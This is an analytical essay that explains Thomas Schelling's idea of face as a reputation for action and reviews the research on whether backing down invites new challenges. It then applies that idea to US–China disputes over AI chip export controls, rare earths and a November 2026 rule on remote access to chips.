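# Schelling's Concept of Face and the US–China AI Rivalry

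## What Schelling meant by face

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied how adversaries bargain when each can hurt the other. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on military threats in the nuclear age, he used "face" in a narrow sense to mean a country's reputation for action, which is what other countries' leaders expect it to do. He held that this reputation was one of the few things worth fighting over, because if a government gives way in one dispute, its adversaries may stop believing its threats in others.

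Schelling wrote about face with military and territorial disputes over Berlin, Korea and small islands off the Chinese coast in mind. The United States and China now dispute the sale of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the supply of minerals that chipmakers need, and the terms on which the two governments might talk about AI at all. A government that has issued a threat in one of these disputes has to consider what the other side will conclude if it backs down, which is the problem Schelling wrote about. Whether his idea helps explain why such disputes are hard to calm depends on what he meant by face, and readers have often taken him to mean something cruder.

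### Threats that are hard to believe

Schelling came to the subject through foreign aid. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) describes how he joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, in 1948 and later reviewed aid proposals for the White House. He turned seriously to military questions only after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on national security.

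The central idea already appears in Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller can guess that he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has good reason to believe him. The bet is a commitment, a step that leaves someone worse off if he does not do what he said he would. It gives the buyer credibility, which is the degree to which others believe that he will carry out a threat or promise.

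During the Cold War the American government had a much worse version of the buyer's problem. It had promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, and its leaders could see that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy American cities in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose early research Schelling supported at Harvard, recalled in *Thomas C. Schelling* (2016) that the United States could hardly make a credible threat to commit suicide, and that most scholars saw little way out. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, opens with the same problem. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

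His answer was that a government can put itself in a position where it would be very hard not to fight. West Berlin, a Western-held enclave deep inside communist East Germany, had an American garrison of about 7,000, too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and after their deaths no American president could have let the matter drop. A government can also commit itself politically. When Congress passed a resolution in 1955 on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan), Schelling thought it enlarged the American obligation as well as announcing it, because Washington could no longer back out without a heavy loss of prestige. He added that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small piece of the world.

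These are mostly cases of deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Schelling coined the word compellence for a threat or pressure meant to make someone do something or stop what they are already doing. The two differ largely in who has to act first. A government that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, indefinitely if deterrence works. One that wants to compel usually has to start hurting the other side, or commit itself to start, and continue until the other side complies. It has to set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. Both its threat and its promise to stop must be believable. An adversary told to retreat a mile will want to know that he won't then be pushed back a second mile, and he can be confident of that only if the government has a long record of keeping its assurances.

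### Interdependent commitments

A government may want to use garrisons and resolutions to commit itself even over places that matter little to it. Schelling's explanation was the interdependence of commitments, the claim that failing to act on one makes others doubt the rest. He argued that American threats were interdependent in this way. Washington in effect told Moscow that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe that it would react in another.

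Schelling's main case was Berlin. He thought that if the Soviets had scared the Americans out of the city, the worst damage would have been to Soviet leaders' expectations of how the United States would act elsewhere. In his view, it would be bad if Europeans or Latin Americans came to think the United States immoral or cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets stopped expecting it to act.

He then extended the argument to an imaginary Soviet attack on California. Aside from whether Americans in the East would want to defend the state, he argued, Washington would have to, because if it let the Soviets take California, it could not persuade them that it would defend Oregon, Florida or Massachusetts. If Washington gave up California and then attacked in full force when the Soviets reached for Texas, Schelling joked, they "could sue for breach of promise", since the first surrender had implied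 that they could have Texas too. The Americans would be at fault for communicating badly. He concluded that deterrence abroad often depends on giving a distant place some of the status of California.

The example is persuasive partly because it is so extreme. Everyone puts California and Texas in the same class, so a retreat from one would strongly affect what people expected in the other. People can disagree about which places abroad belong together, and Schelling knew it. He doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as it could with Britain, however many treaties it signed. The identification existed only if Soviet leaders believed in it, and neither side fully controlled what they believed. His account of Berlin also implies that a government could disappoint expectations about one half of a city and keep its credibility in the other half, where the line was clear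 and its troops stood on it. When East Germany built its wall across the city in 1961, the Western powers let it stand. Schelling said that this did them some harm, since some people had expected them to act, but a few years later he still described West Berlin as one of the most impregnable outposts of modern times.

### Chicken, and the passage on face

Schelling defines face at the end of the book's next chapter, after discussing the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both may die. As a single contest, the game is senseless because the prize is so small. Schelling argued that the main stake is usually what each side will expect of the other later. A driver who yields tonight teaches the other to expect him to yield tomorrow. Schelling suggested that a driver who means to stop giving way before he reaches the shoulder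 may be safer keeping to the centre of the road than giving up six inches each night, because after repeated concessions the other driver has no reason to believe he will stop. Likewise, if the United States yielded on Cuba and then on Puerto Rico, it might struggle to convince the Soviets that it would go to war over Key West.

In a made-up example of this game, a crash is worth −10 to each driver, winning is worth 1, swerving alone is worth −1, and both swerving is worth 0. A driver then does better to keep straight only if the chance that the other will keep straight is below one in ten. If he stakes his reputation beforehand, so that swerving alone is worth −6, he does better to keep straight as long as that chance is below one in five. He is now more willing to risk a crash, which gives the other driver more reason to swerve. Jervis stressed that the manoeuvre works by making it worse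 to back down. This also makes it dangerous, because the other driver may have staked his reputation too.

Conversable Economist's *Fighting in a Canoe* (2022) reprints the few paragraphs in which Schelling defined face. He began with the common complaint that face is frivolous and that a mature government should be able to swallow its pride. He agreed that false pride tempts officials into foolish risks, such as bullying a small country that has insulted them. But he distinguished a more serious kind of face, which consists of what other countries' leaders believe about how a country will behave. Few parts of the world are worth the risk of a serious war in themselves, he argued, "especially when taken slice by slice", but defending one of them may still be worthwhile if it preserves a government's commitments in other places and at later times.

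Schelling wrote that the United States lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face for itself and the United Nations rather than to save South Korea for the South Koreans, and that "it was undoubtedly worth it".

Schelling did not show enough to justify the word "undoubtedly". His claim holds only if Soviet leaders would have drawn large conclusions from an American failure to fight, and he offered no evidence about what they would have concluded. In his earlier chapter, he also said that nobody in May 1950 could have confidently predicted how the United States would respond to an invasion of South Korea, and he recalled that Secretary of State Dean Acheson had placed the country outside the American defence perimeter. So the war can hardly have protected a firm expectation that Washington would defend South Korea. It makes more sense as an attempt to stop the Soviets from learning that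 they could seize territory with little resistance. Schelling made that argument explicitly about India, which China had attacked in 1962 and to which the United States had made almost no formal promise.

### Pride, honour and *mianzi*

Schelling said that by face he did not mean a country's "worth", "status" or "honor". The distinction matters because the everyday word has all of these meanings, and because that usage came into English from Chinese.

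The anthropologist Hu Hsien-chin published the standard account of the two Chinese words for face in 1944, and the psychologist Ho reviews it in *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior* (1980). *Mianzi* (*mien-tzu* in the older spelling) is prestige that a person gains through success and display. *Lian* (*lien*) is society's confidence in a person's moral character, and someone who loses it can no longer function properly in the community. Ho found the distinction sound but the words less strictly separated than Hu suggested, since in ordinary speech people often say *lian* when they mean *mianzi*. He also pointed out that a person may have *mianzi* through family or position without having striven for it.

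Hu's essay then reached Western sociology. Erving Goffman's 1955 paper on "face-work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967), defines face as the positive social value a person claims through the stance others think he has taken in an encounter. A footnote in the paper cites Hu and other writers on China, a debt that few readers notice, according to Qi's *Reconstructing the concept of face in cultural sociology*. Goffman also distinguished pride, which people show when they keep up their face out of duty to themselves, from honour, which they show when they do so out of duty to a wider group.

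All of these are judgements of a person's standing, whereas Schelling's face is a prediction of conduct. Other governments may despise a regime and still be sure that it will carry out its threats, or admire one that they expect to give in. The one overlap is with Goffman, who observed that a person fears losing face partly because others may take it as a sign that they need not consider his feelings in future, and that the fear weakens among people he will never meet again. Schelling reasoned similarly about repeated disputes. Jervis based his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, on a combination of the two writers' ideas.

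Saying that Beijing will not back down because Chinese people care about face merges the two senses. Ho rejected an earlier version of this argument, made by two Western scholars writing about Hong Kong. They had claimed that face explained "almost too much" once one added a traditional belief that the Chinese way of doing things is the only way. Ho replied that they had explained nothing and had only attached a label, like someone who says a schoolboy fails to do his homework because he is lazy. He thought that every society had some concern for face, and that the Chinese were more conscious of it partly because there had been Chinese words for it since the fourth century BC.

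The same caution applies to explanations of Beijing's policy. Most of Schelling's cases of a government protecting its face are American. Jervis adds a Soviet case, in which Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy at the Vienna summit that he could not retreat from his pledge to drive the West out of Berlin. If Chinese leaders refuse to yield in a public dispute, analysts should first check whether any government would have refused in the same position, with the same threats already made. Culture may shape which gestures count as humiliating, but culture alone is poor evidence of what a government will do.

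### What face is for, and when to give it up

A few lines after his remark on Korea, Schelling wrote that the value of face is "not absolute", and that preserving it can be worth some cost and risk without being worth it on every occasion. Several scholars have nevertheless read him as saying that no place is too small to fight for. Mitton (2015), in *Selling Schelling Short*, goes through their quotations and objects that they leave out the context. The political scientists Ted Hopf and Daryl Press each open a book with a sentence of Schelling's about face, and Hopf describes a doctrine under which the United States had to act however trivial the territory.

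Mitton finds the underlying logic in Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats reputation as a bargaining tool. Schelling's example is a trade union that negotiates with many employers, facing an employer that deals with no other union. The union can plausibly say that conceding to this employer would hurt it in negotiations with the others, an argument the employer can't make. Similarly, when two parties expect to negotiate repeatedly, each can argue that giving way now would change what the other expects of it next time. Schelling called these continuous negotiations, and Mitton argues that the Cold War passages in *Arms and Influence* describe them.

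Mitton is right on his main point, that face in Schelling's sense has no value of its own and a government protects it in order to protect its other commitments. He is less convincing when he treats the strong statements about Korea and Berlin as remarks about one rivalry, since Schelling defined face as the interdependence of any country's commitments and plainly thought that a country's reputation in one part of the world affected its reputation in others. Mitton also accepts that American officials often held the crude version, among them Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, who warned that if an American commitment became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to ruin. Jervis wondered whether Schelling's logic was so persuasive that policymakers began to behave as it described. Mitton's narrower reading is enough for the United States and China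 in any case, because the same two governments meet in one dispute after another.

Schelling warned against attaching face to "an unworthy enterprise" if a clash is inevitable, because a commitment of face, like any threat, harms the country that made it when it fails. His example was Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. He suspected that Washington would have preferred to see it fall in 1949. But by 1958 the island had become an issue between the United States and communist China, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles believed the Americans could not leave it under duress. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had also moved many of his best troops there, which strengthened the American commitment. The United States had a commitment that it might have preferred not to have, and no graceful way to drop it. Schelling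 also advised a government that cannot back down to help its adversary do so without losing face.

An invented example shows what a government would need to know to tell a case like Korea from one like Quemoy. A state holds a place worth 1 to it, and defending that place would mean losses worth 3. It also holds ten other places worth 2 each. For simplicity, a defence always succeeds, and the state loses any of the ten that an adversary later challenges. If the state defends the first place, each of the ten has a 10% chance of being challenged.

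Suppose that yielding raises this chance to 40%. The state then loses the first place, worth 1, and can expect to lose a further 10 × 0.30 × 2 = 6 elsewhere. Its expected loss is 7 if it yields and 3 if it defends, so it should defend, even though the place alone would not justify a loss of 3. If yielding raises the chance only to 12%, the expected loss elsewhere is 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4. The total loss from yielding is then 1.4, so the state should yield. It should defend only if yielding would raise the chance above 20%.

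The 6 in the first case is the value of face, and it comes entirely from the value of the other ten places. With only two other places at stake, the loss from yielding would be just 2.2 even if the chance of a challenge jumped to 40%, and the state should yield. A real government would also have to count the risk that a defence leads to a larger war, which pushes the loss from standing firm well above 3. It can estimate most of these quantities, at least roughly, from what it knows about itself, but the rise in the chance of a challenge depends on how far observers revise their expectations after a single retreat. The argument for protecting face depends on this rise, which Schelling assumed was large for Soviet leaders.

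## Does backing down damage a state's reputation?

Schelling's case for protecting face rests on the claims that other governments predict what a state will do from what it has done before, apply the lesson of one dispute to other issues or regions, and press a state harder after it backs down. If any of these claims is false, a government that yields loses only what it gives up in the dispute at hand. Political scientists have tested the claims by studying reputation for resolve, which is the belief, based on a state's past conduct, that it will stand firm.

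### What leaders looked at during crises

The sceptics' best evidence comes from archives. Press's doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, which he later developed into the book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), examined how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviets repeatedly made threats and then backed down in those years, so officials who judged them by their record should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press found that Soviet credibility grew instead, as he would expect if officials were looking at Soviet power and how much the Soviets had at stake. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations, though.

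In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) also examines Germany in the 1930s. He argues that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. The claim is bold because people who warn against retreat usually cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler did tell his generals in August 1939 that his enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich. It is hard to tell how much Munich influenced him, since by then the military balance also gave him reason to discount their threats. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*, quotes Press's general conclusion that others will believe a threat backed by power and interest "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

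Jonathan Mercer reached a similar view through psychology. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he argued that leaders attribute another state's behavior to its character when they dislike the behavior and to its circumstances when they welcome it. They see an adversary that stands firm as stubborn and expect it to stand firm again, but if it yields, they credit the situation and infer little about how it will act in the next dispute. An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for resolve, but hardly ever one for weakness. The reverse holds for allies, because leaders are disappointed when an ally yields and so blame its character. If Mercer is right, Washington should worry more about what Tokyo concludes from an American retreat than about what Beijing concludes.

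Mercer studied the crises before the First World War and those around the Korean War. In a passage reprinted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), he reports that leaders did worry about their reputations in these crises, but often mistakenly. Mercer's example is Dean Acheson, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea. This casts some doubt on Schelling's remark about the war, but since the United States did fight, no archive can show what Soviet leaders would have concluded if it had stayed out.

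Mercer also objects on logical grounds that people who believe in reputation take strategists to be "blissfully unaware of recursion", as The American Conservative quotes him. Leaders know that other governments care about their reputations, so they may discount a show of toughness that a government puts on for their benefit, or expect a government that has just been embarrassed to be tougher next time.

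Governments that have backed down do sometimes act more aggressively afterward. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, give the example of the Ford administration, which responded aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 to show resolve after Vietnam. They also cite a study by Clare and Danilovic, which found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in a past crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. An adversary that understood this might hesitate to press a government that had just yielded.

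### Where a reputation would show up

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that reputation matters. Their main reply to Press is that he treats reputation as an alternative to power and interests, when it partly works through them. Leaders cannot directly observe how much another government cares about something, so they estimate it partly from what that government did before. They may then say that an opponent cares little about an issue without mentioning the past behavior that led them to think so. During a crisis, leaders focus on new information, such as troop movements and the course of negotiations, because they already considered the opponent's record when deciding whether to start the crisis.

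Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would negotiate, as he thought it had in every colonial dispute since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. The Argentines discussed this history before they invaded. A researcher who read only the documents from the weeks after the invasion would find the claim that Britain didn't care enough about the islands to fight, but no direct sign of where that idea came from. Britain then fought and retook the islands. So a state's reputation can lead others to challenge it even when that reputation poorly predicts what the state will do.

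Press accepted that if leaders used an adversary's record to judge its interests, this would count as evidence for reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that he paid little attention to this possibility in his cases. Their objection is weaker for Berlin. If each Soviet retreat had convinced Western officials that Moscow cared less about the city, Soviet threats should have lost force, unless growing Soviet power made up for it. Soviet retreats may have weakened the threats while growing Soviet power strengthened them, and it is hard to separate the two effects using the archives.

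### The Syrian red line

The scholarly dispute became public in 2013. In August 2012 President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war a red line. A year later the Syrian military killed some 1,400 people with sarin gas near Damascus. Secretary of State John Kerry argued that American credibility depended on following through. Opponents of air strikes, including Stephen Walt and Fareed Zakaria, replied that a generation of research had shown such worries to be silly, and commentators pointed to the work of Hopf, Mercer and Press.

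In *Selling Schelling Short*, written partly in answer to the three scholars, Mitton argues that they tested a cruder theory than Schelling's. Press, for example, compared a "Past Actions theory", in which a state's record settles whether others believe its threats, with a "Current Calculus theory", in which only present power and interests count. Evidence against the first theory doesn't show that a state's record is irrelevant. Mitton expects the record to matter in repeated dealings between the same two states and when one crisis closely resembles another. He thinks it is as wrong to say that backing down never has consequences as to say that American credibility in Ukraine depended on what Washington did in Syria.

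Mitton's reading of the Syrian case is less convincing. Obama threatened air strikes, and President Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons, which Mitton counts as a success that preserved American credibility with Assad. But Washington neither carried out the strikes nor simply dropped the threat, so the outcome is weak evidence of how either would have affected its reputation. In December 2014, international inspectors also reported compelling evidence of chlorine attacks in Syria, and witnesses had seen helicopters, which suggested the government was responsible.

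By then the two camps disagreed less than the public argument suggested. A sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that America's record probably influences how potential adversaries see it, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two camps still disagreed about how large the effect is and how far it carries over from one dispute to others.

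### Do states that yield face more challenges?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tried to measure both. They used a database of 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. They scored this as 1 in the following year and reduced the score by 0.1 each year, so that it reached zero after a decade. They excluded stalemates and compromises because observers could interpret those either way.

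They then compared countries, controlling for military capabilities, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of recent disputes. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to defend a minor place, an increase of that size would make the losses from defending and from yielding nearly equal. But the absolute risk is much smaller than in that example, because most pairs of countries have no militarised dispute in most years.

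Standing firm seemed to help as well. A country that had not won by force in the previous ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. Earlier studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors found that states which had been conciliatory in a past crisis did worse later against the same opponent, but they often found a similar effect for states that had bullied.

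The effect was weaker when the new dispute was less like the old one. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked only at possible challengers other than the country that had won the concession, yielding raised the risk of a challenge by about 60%. The issue in dispute mattered more. A state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, whereas backing down over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. The pattern was much the same for disputes over a country's regime but did not hold for disputes over policy. A change of leader made no clear difference.

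This evidence supports a moderate version of Schelling's argument. If the United States had retreated over Berlin, Soviet leaders could well have learned that they could press again there. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a retreat in one place weakens a country's threats everywhere.

### States choose when to yield

These comparisons have a selection problem, because states decide which disputes to enter and when to give way. Suppose that 100 strong states and 100 weak ones each had a dispute last year, and that 10 of the strong states and 50 of the weak ones yielded. This year each strong state has a 5% chance of facing a challenge and each weak state a 20% chance, whatever it did last year. We should then expect 10.5 challenges among the 60 states that yielded, a rate of 17.5%, and 14.5 among the 140 that stood firm, a rate of about 10%. The states that yielded are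 about 1.7 times as likely to face a challenge, even though nobody has learned anything from their conduct.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military strength, which removes this bias. They also found that controlling for the number of disputes a country had been in reduced their estimate from more than two and a half times to more than twice. In another test, they looked only at changes over time within each pair of countries, which removes any lasting difference between pairs, and the effect remained. They couldn't control for everything that changes over time. For example, a domestic crisis may lead a government to yield one year and attract a challenge the next.

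Selection can also hide an effect. Governments that expect a retreat to ruin their reputation will try hard not to retreat, so the retreats we observe may be mostly those that would do little damage anyway. Challengers also tend to avoid states that they expect to fight back. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimate, and I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of two.

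### Experiments and surveys

An experiment avoids the selection problem because the researcher decides what each state has done. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described a crisis between two unnamed countries to American citizens and asked them to judge the countries' resolve. The researchers varied many features at once, including each country's military capabilities, its stakes, its conduct in past crises, and whether it had taken steps such as issuing public threats or mobilising troops. This design, known as a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's separate effect.

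The respondents relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, costly signals and past actions. Press and Schelling were each partly right about them, since the respondents considered both a country's record and its present position. They also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about costly signals and democracies. The finding about past actions comes mainly from ordinary citizens, who read a short description of each country's record. Real leaders have to decide which past episodes are relevant and what they meant.

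After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. According to Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, some observers saw proof that Beijing would use force, and others saw that it had not followed through on its threats. The researchers surveyed 13,051 people in eleven Indo-Pacific countries in 2022, asking them to imagine a deadly accidental clash between their country and China. In the scenario, China then demanded the arrest of their commander and privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Respondents estimated how likely China was to carry out each threat and to back down.

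China's record made little visible difference to respondents' estimates of what it would do. China has used force against India, Vietnam and the Philippines or seized territory from them, but people there did not rate it as more likely to use force than people elsewhere did. In recent decades China has imposed economic punishments far more often than it has fought, yet respondents on average put the chance of economic punishment at 64.4% and the chance of force at 64.2%. Australians and South Koreans, whose countries have faced Chinese sanctions, gave above-average estimates for economic punishment, but so did New Zealanders, whose country is not on the paper's list of targets.

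Respondents' feelings towards China mattered more. Those who felt cold towards China gave it a 41% chance of backing down, against 55% among those who felt warm. The survey cannot show whether the dislike or the belief that China would stand firm came first. The eleven countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to rule out an effect of past conduct. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that foreigners will read a state's record as its government intends.

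### From military crises to trade and technology

Nearly all of this evidence concerns disputes in which someone threatened or used force, but reputation may matter elsewhere too. In a War on the Rocks article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research that found reputation effects in sovereign debt markets and economic sanctions. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home also shape foreign expectations, perhaps as much as their foreign policy does. They cite a report that one of President Reagan's domestic decisions impressed Soviet officials. If domestic choices can affect a leader's reputation abroad, a trade dispute presumably could too.

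The United States and China bargain repeatedly over the same goods, so a retreat on one export control (a rule that bans sending certain goods abroad or requires a licence to do so) could plausibly encourage pressure on the next. Such a retreat should be much weaker evidence of whether Washington would defend Taiwan. Chubb and colleagues give an example of uneven resolve from China's 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed atoll. Beijing kept its navy away from the scene but increased its economic and political pressure, and eventually took control of the shoal.

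The effect may also be weaker in trade than in war. Trade disputes often end in compromises, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out of their main measure because they are ambiguous. The pattern they found in disputes over territory also did not appear in disputes over policy, the category closest to trade rules.

A government that yields in a trade dispute may also reveal economic dependence rather than weak resolve. If China restricted exports of a mineral and Washington relaxed an export control in response, Chinese officials would learn that American industry could not easily do without the mineral. Press thinks leaders look for this kind of information about power and interests, and it would give Beijing a reason to use the same restriction again. The information would lose its value once American firms found other suppliers, even if Chinese officials still held the same view of American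 resolve.

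## Threats and reversals over AI chips, 2022–2026

Companies train and run AI models mostly on specialised chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs many of these chips. A company with fewer or slower chips has to train less capable models or serve fewer users. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to export the fastest of these chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a steady expansion of the controls since then, though "in fits and starts". Nvidia responded to the controls by designing slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, including the H20.

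In a footnote to his discussion of the game of chicken, Schelling separated contests by what the loser gives up. In a pure test case, only reputation and precedent are at stake. Sometimes the players or onlookers attach a prize, such as leadership of a gang. In other contests, the loser gives up the thing in dispute, as when a driver makes way for someone hogging the road. Schelling added that reputation is usually at stake even then.

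Most chip disputes resemble the hogged road, in that they involve material stakes as well as reputation. An export licence gives Chinese firms computing power, and a mineral ban deprives American factories of materials, whatever anyone concludes about either government's resolve. A government that holds out may simply want the chips or the minerals, so its stubbornness is not in itself evidence that it is protecting face.

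### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. American officials had long described export controls as security rules that they would not trade away. But in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had made the sales part of a deal over magnets. American manufacturers could not easily make these magnets without Chinese rare earths, a group of metals whose processing China dominates. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

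Chinese officials had at least as much reason to conclude from this that Washington needed magnets and wanted the revenue as to conclude that it lacked resolve.

After the concession, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported in August that remarks by Lutnick had contributed to this. He had said on television that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, some senior Chinese officials found this insulting. The Chinese government never publicly gave his remarks as its reason.

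If the report is right, the officials reacted out of injured pride rather than concern for face in Schelling's sense. An insult on television gave nobody a reason to expect China to yield in a later dispute. Lutnick had also given Beijing a practical reason to refuse the chips by saying that the purpose of selling them was to make China dependent.

The next confrontation began on 30 September 2025, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which would have required licences even for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November. He and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended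 its October controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year, and the tariff never took effect.

China also suspended an older ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for wider American chip controls, and credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. That claim is about China's leverage, and would hold even if nobody in Beijing had formed a view of American resolve.

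In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the export rules' measure of processing power. Beijing hesitated again. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted. Later that month it reported that the government had approved some purchases. The desire for self-sufficiency explains this hesitation better than face does. Accepting the H200 would hardly have made China look weak, but it would have taken customers from Chinese chipmakers that Beijing wanted to build up.

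### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule aimed at these rentals. The rule took effect when the government formally published it on 19 November, so accounts differ about its date.

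The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up.

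Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Chinese firms can still rent capacity in data centres in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*).

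Some American politicians defended the rule in terms Schelling would have recognised. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar said that the rule "sends a message to the CCP that America is serious". He also said that it would keep chips out of Chinese hands and protect America's lead in AI, which are reasons to support the rule whether or not it sends a message.

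Domestic politics probably explains the rule's timing better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille's (2026) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. While BIS was finishing the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

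The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to CNN reporting relayed by ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). BIS (2026) very unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, one of the best-known American supporters of selling its chips to China. The company reinstated him within about a week of the rule, which had restricted Chinese access to those chips.

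### Beijing's threat

China's foreign ministry responded on 17 November by promising that China would take necessary measures to protect its rights and interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The promise is unconditional, but Beijing can decide which measures are necessary.

In a more specific statement the same day, the Commerce Ministry complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and said it hoped for a return to consultation. It then threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the translation given by Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Chinese text (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) contains the same condition. Neither version gives a deadline, names a countermeasure or specifies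 what Washington would have to do to avoid one.

The threat was compellent because it demanded that Washington stop something it had already announced, but it was incomplete by Schelling's standard for such threats. The American rule, by contrast, sets a deadline and defines compliance, although it is aimed at companies rather than at Beijing. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

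The rule took effect within two days, which on a plain reading met Beijing's condition. But Chinese officials can still say they are waiting to see whether Washington really insists, because the rule is open for public comment until 19 January and its effect depends on enforcement. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

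The vague wording suggests that Beijing was staking little face. If a government promises to ban gallium exports on 1 December, everyone can see on 2 December whether it did. The Commerce Ministry's statement set no such date. The vagueness may have been deliberate, or it may have been the standard language of a ministry that had a day to respond and wanted to avoid disrupting a summit that week.

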